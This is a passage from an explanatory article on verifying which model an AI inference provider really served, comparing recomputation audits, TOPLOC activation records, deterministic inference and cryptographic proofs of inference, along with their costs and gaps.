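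Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes tools that use this technology for another purpose, protecting the company's model weights and its users' data. A vendor could use the same hardware to prevent theft without giving customers any attestation of which model answered them.

### Recomputing answers

An auditor with the weights can also check responses after the host has sent them. The auditor can pick these at random from ordinary customers' traffic, with the customers' permission, so the host can't tell when it answers a request whether the response will be checked. If the host substituted 10 per cent of all responses, a random sample of 30 would include at least one substituted response 96 per cent of the time.

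In the seed-based test by Karvonen and colleagues, the auditor runs the prompt and the finished answer through the model together, which is often three to five times faster than generating the answer again. With false alarms kept below 1 per cent, the test separated 4-bit from 16-bit versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B almost perfectly after 1,000 tokens. It needed 10,000 tokens to do equally well when the only change was storing the model's working memory of the conversation at 8 bits.

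The auditor has to know both the seed and how the host's sampler uses it. No seed is needed at temperature 0, so Karvonen and colleagues could test five public hosts of Llama 3.1 8B in November 2025. They used 2,000 prompts and about 500,000 output tokens per host. Groq's answers were close to the 16-bit reference, and SiliconFlow's resembled an 8-bit version, which is what it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more. Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older prompt format and system prompt, which probably explains much of the difference, so the result doesn't show that their service was worse.

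If auditors test only at temperature 0, a dishonest host has another way to recognise an audit. The host could serve the real model when a customer requests that temperature and a cheaper one for all other requests.

TOPLOC, another 2025 method, doesn't need a seed. The host records the 128 largest values in the model's last hidden layer in a compact form, and an auditor with the weights can recalculate them. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) used TOPLOC to check work done on strangers' computers while training a reasoning model. Checking was up to 100 times faster than generating the responses. The system could check a random sample, reward valid work and penalise invalid work, which gave contributors a reason to be honest every time.

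Karvonen and colleagues report that TOPLOC's fixed threshold failed to detect small changes such as quantization. Their own version, which uses a compressed record of the activations, detected 4-bit weights from only two tokens. Neither method proves that the claimed model wrote the text, because a host could generate an answer with a cheaper model and then run the claimed model over it to produce the right record. That would remove much of the saving, but perhaps not all, because a model processes a finished text faster than it generates one.

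Results would be easier to interpret if a recomputed answer always matched exactly. *EigenAI* (2026) achieved this to the last bit in all 10,000 runs, using fixed software and seeds on two machines with the same type of chip. Results on an older type of chip differed slightly, so the auditor needs the same type of chip as the host. Ordinary services are much less predictable. Cai and colleagues compared several APIs with local copies at temperature 0, and the answers to 100 prompts never matched exactly.

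### Cryptographic proofs

A cryptographic proof lets a customer check which model produced an answer without having the weights. The vendor first publishes a short code that commits it to the weights, then attaches a mathematical proof to each answer that the committed model produced it. In the running example, the host couldn't produce a valid proof for the 10 per cent of answers that came from the cheaper model, whoever had asked for them.

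The time needed to prove a model's computation has fallen quickly. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2024 system called zkLLM that needed 803 seconds to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. At that speed, proving a 2,000-token answer would take about 18 days. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports proving a sequence of 4,096 tokens from the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds on one graphics chip. Proofs with this system take 41 to 50 times as long as the calculation and cost about 6.4 cents for a request of that length. The proof is 135 MiB and takes 19 seconds to check on one processor core. The chance of a false proof passing is negligible, about 1 in 2^103.

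Solberg's proof covers a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because ordinary rounding isn't repeatable enough. This version's first choice of next token matched the 16-bit model's at 86.3 per cent of positions. The proof doesn't cover the 16-bit model, so a host would have to serve the whole-number version to customers. The proofs also leak information, and about 20,000 of them could reveal a closed model's weights, so the system is suitable only for open models.

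Anthropic has developed FlashProve, a system that does hide the weights. According to Solberg, it works on a compressed version of Llama 4 Maverick, the model from the leaderboard dispute, and each proof is about 19 MB. By default it checks only one token of an answer, and it doesn't check the sampling. The demonstration shows that a large vendor can prove the output of a very large model, but it used Meta's model rather than Claude.

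Other researchers save work by checking only part of the calculation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that commits to the whole calculation but reveals only the activations along a path through the network. Making the commitment for Llama 2 7B took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds to produce a proof with zkLLM.

Song's system checks random parts of the calculation as the vendor ran it, so the vendor doesn't need a whole-number version of the model. At the default setting, a vendor could skip just under half of the work on every answer and still pass. Song argues that realistic cheating, such as sending a request to a cheaper model, affects the whole answer and would be caught. Lowering the limit on skipped work from a half to a tenth would make a proof take about 6.6 times as much computation. Song's proofs took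 450 seconds each for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, so it is still unclear how much computation a frontier model would require.

Commercial products are at an early stage. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports that the start-up Attestable announced proofs of this kind in August 2026. The proofs were limited to 16,000 tokens and whole-number calculations, and the company described its measurements as alpha results.

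### What surrounds the weights

Even a perfect proof of the weights wouldn't have revealed the Claude Code faults of spring 2026, which came from the product around the model. But in Song's design the vendor also commits to the hidden prompts, the sampling rule and the software that turns a customer's request into tokens. The proof keeps the prompts secret, so an auditor would have to read them to judge whether they were acceptable. Many system prompts contain details that change, such as the date, so the vendor would also have to commit to the rule for filling them in.

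Routers are easier to check if every answer comes with its own attestation or proof. If a router then sent a request to another model, the customer would see a different hash or receive no valid proof. If the vendor published only a single hash on its website, the customer wouldn't notice the switch.

Safety filters and reasoning summaries often come from separate models. Song leaves these models out of the first version and suggests that each could have its own commitment. Until then, a customer could prove that the named model wrote an answer but not that a filter had let the whole answer through. In Solberg's example from FlashProve, a reply that has been cut short still passes as a valid, shorter reply.
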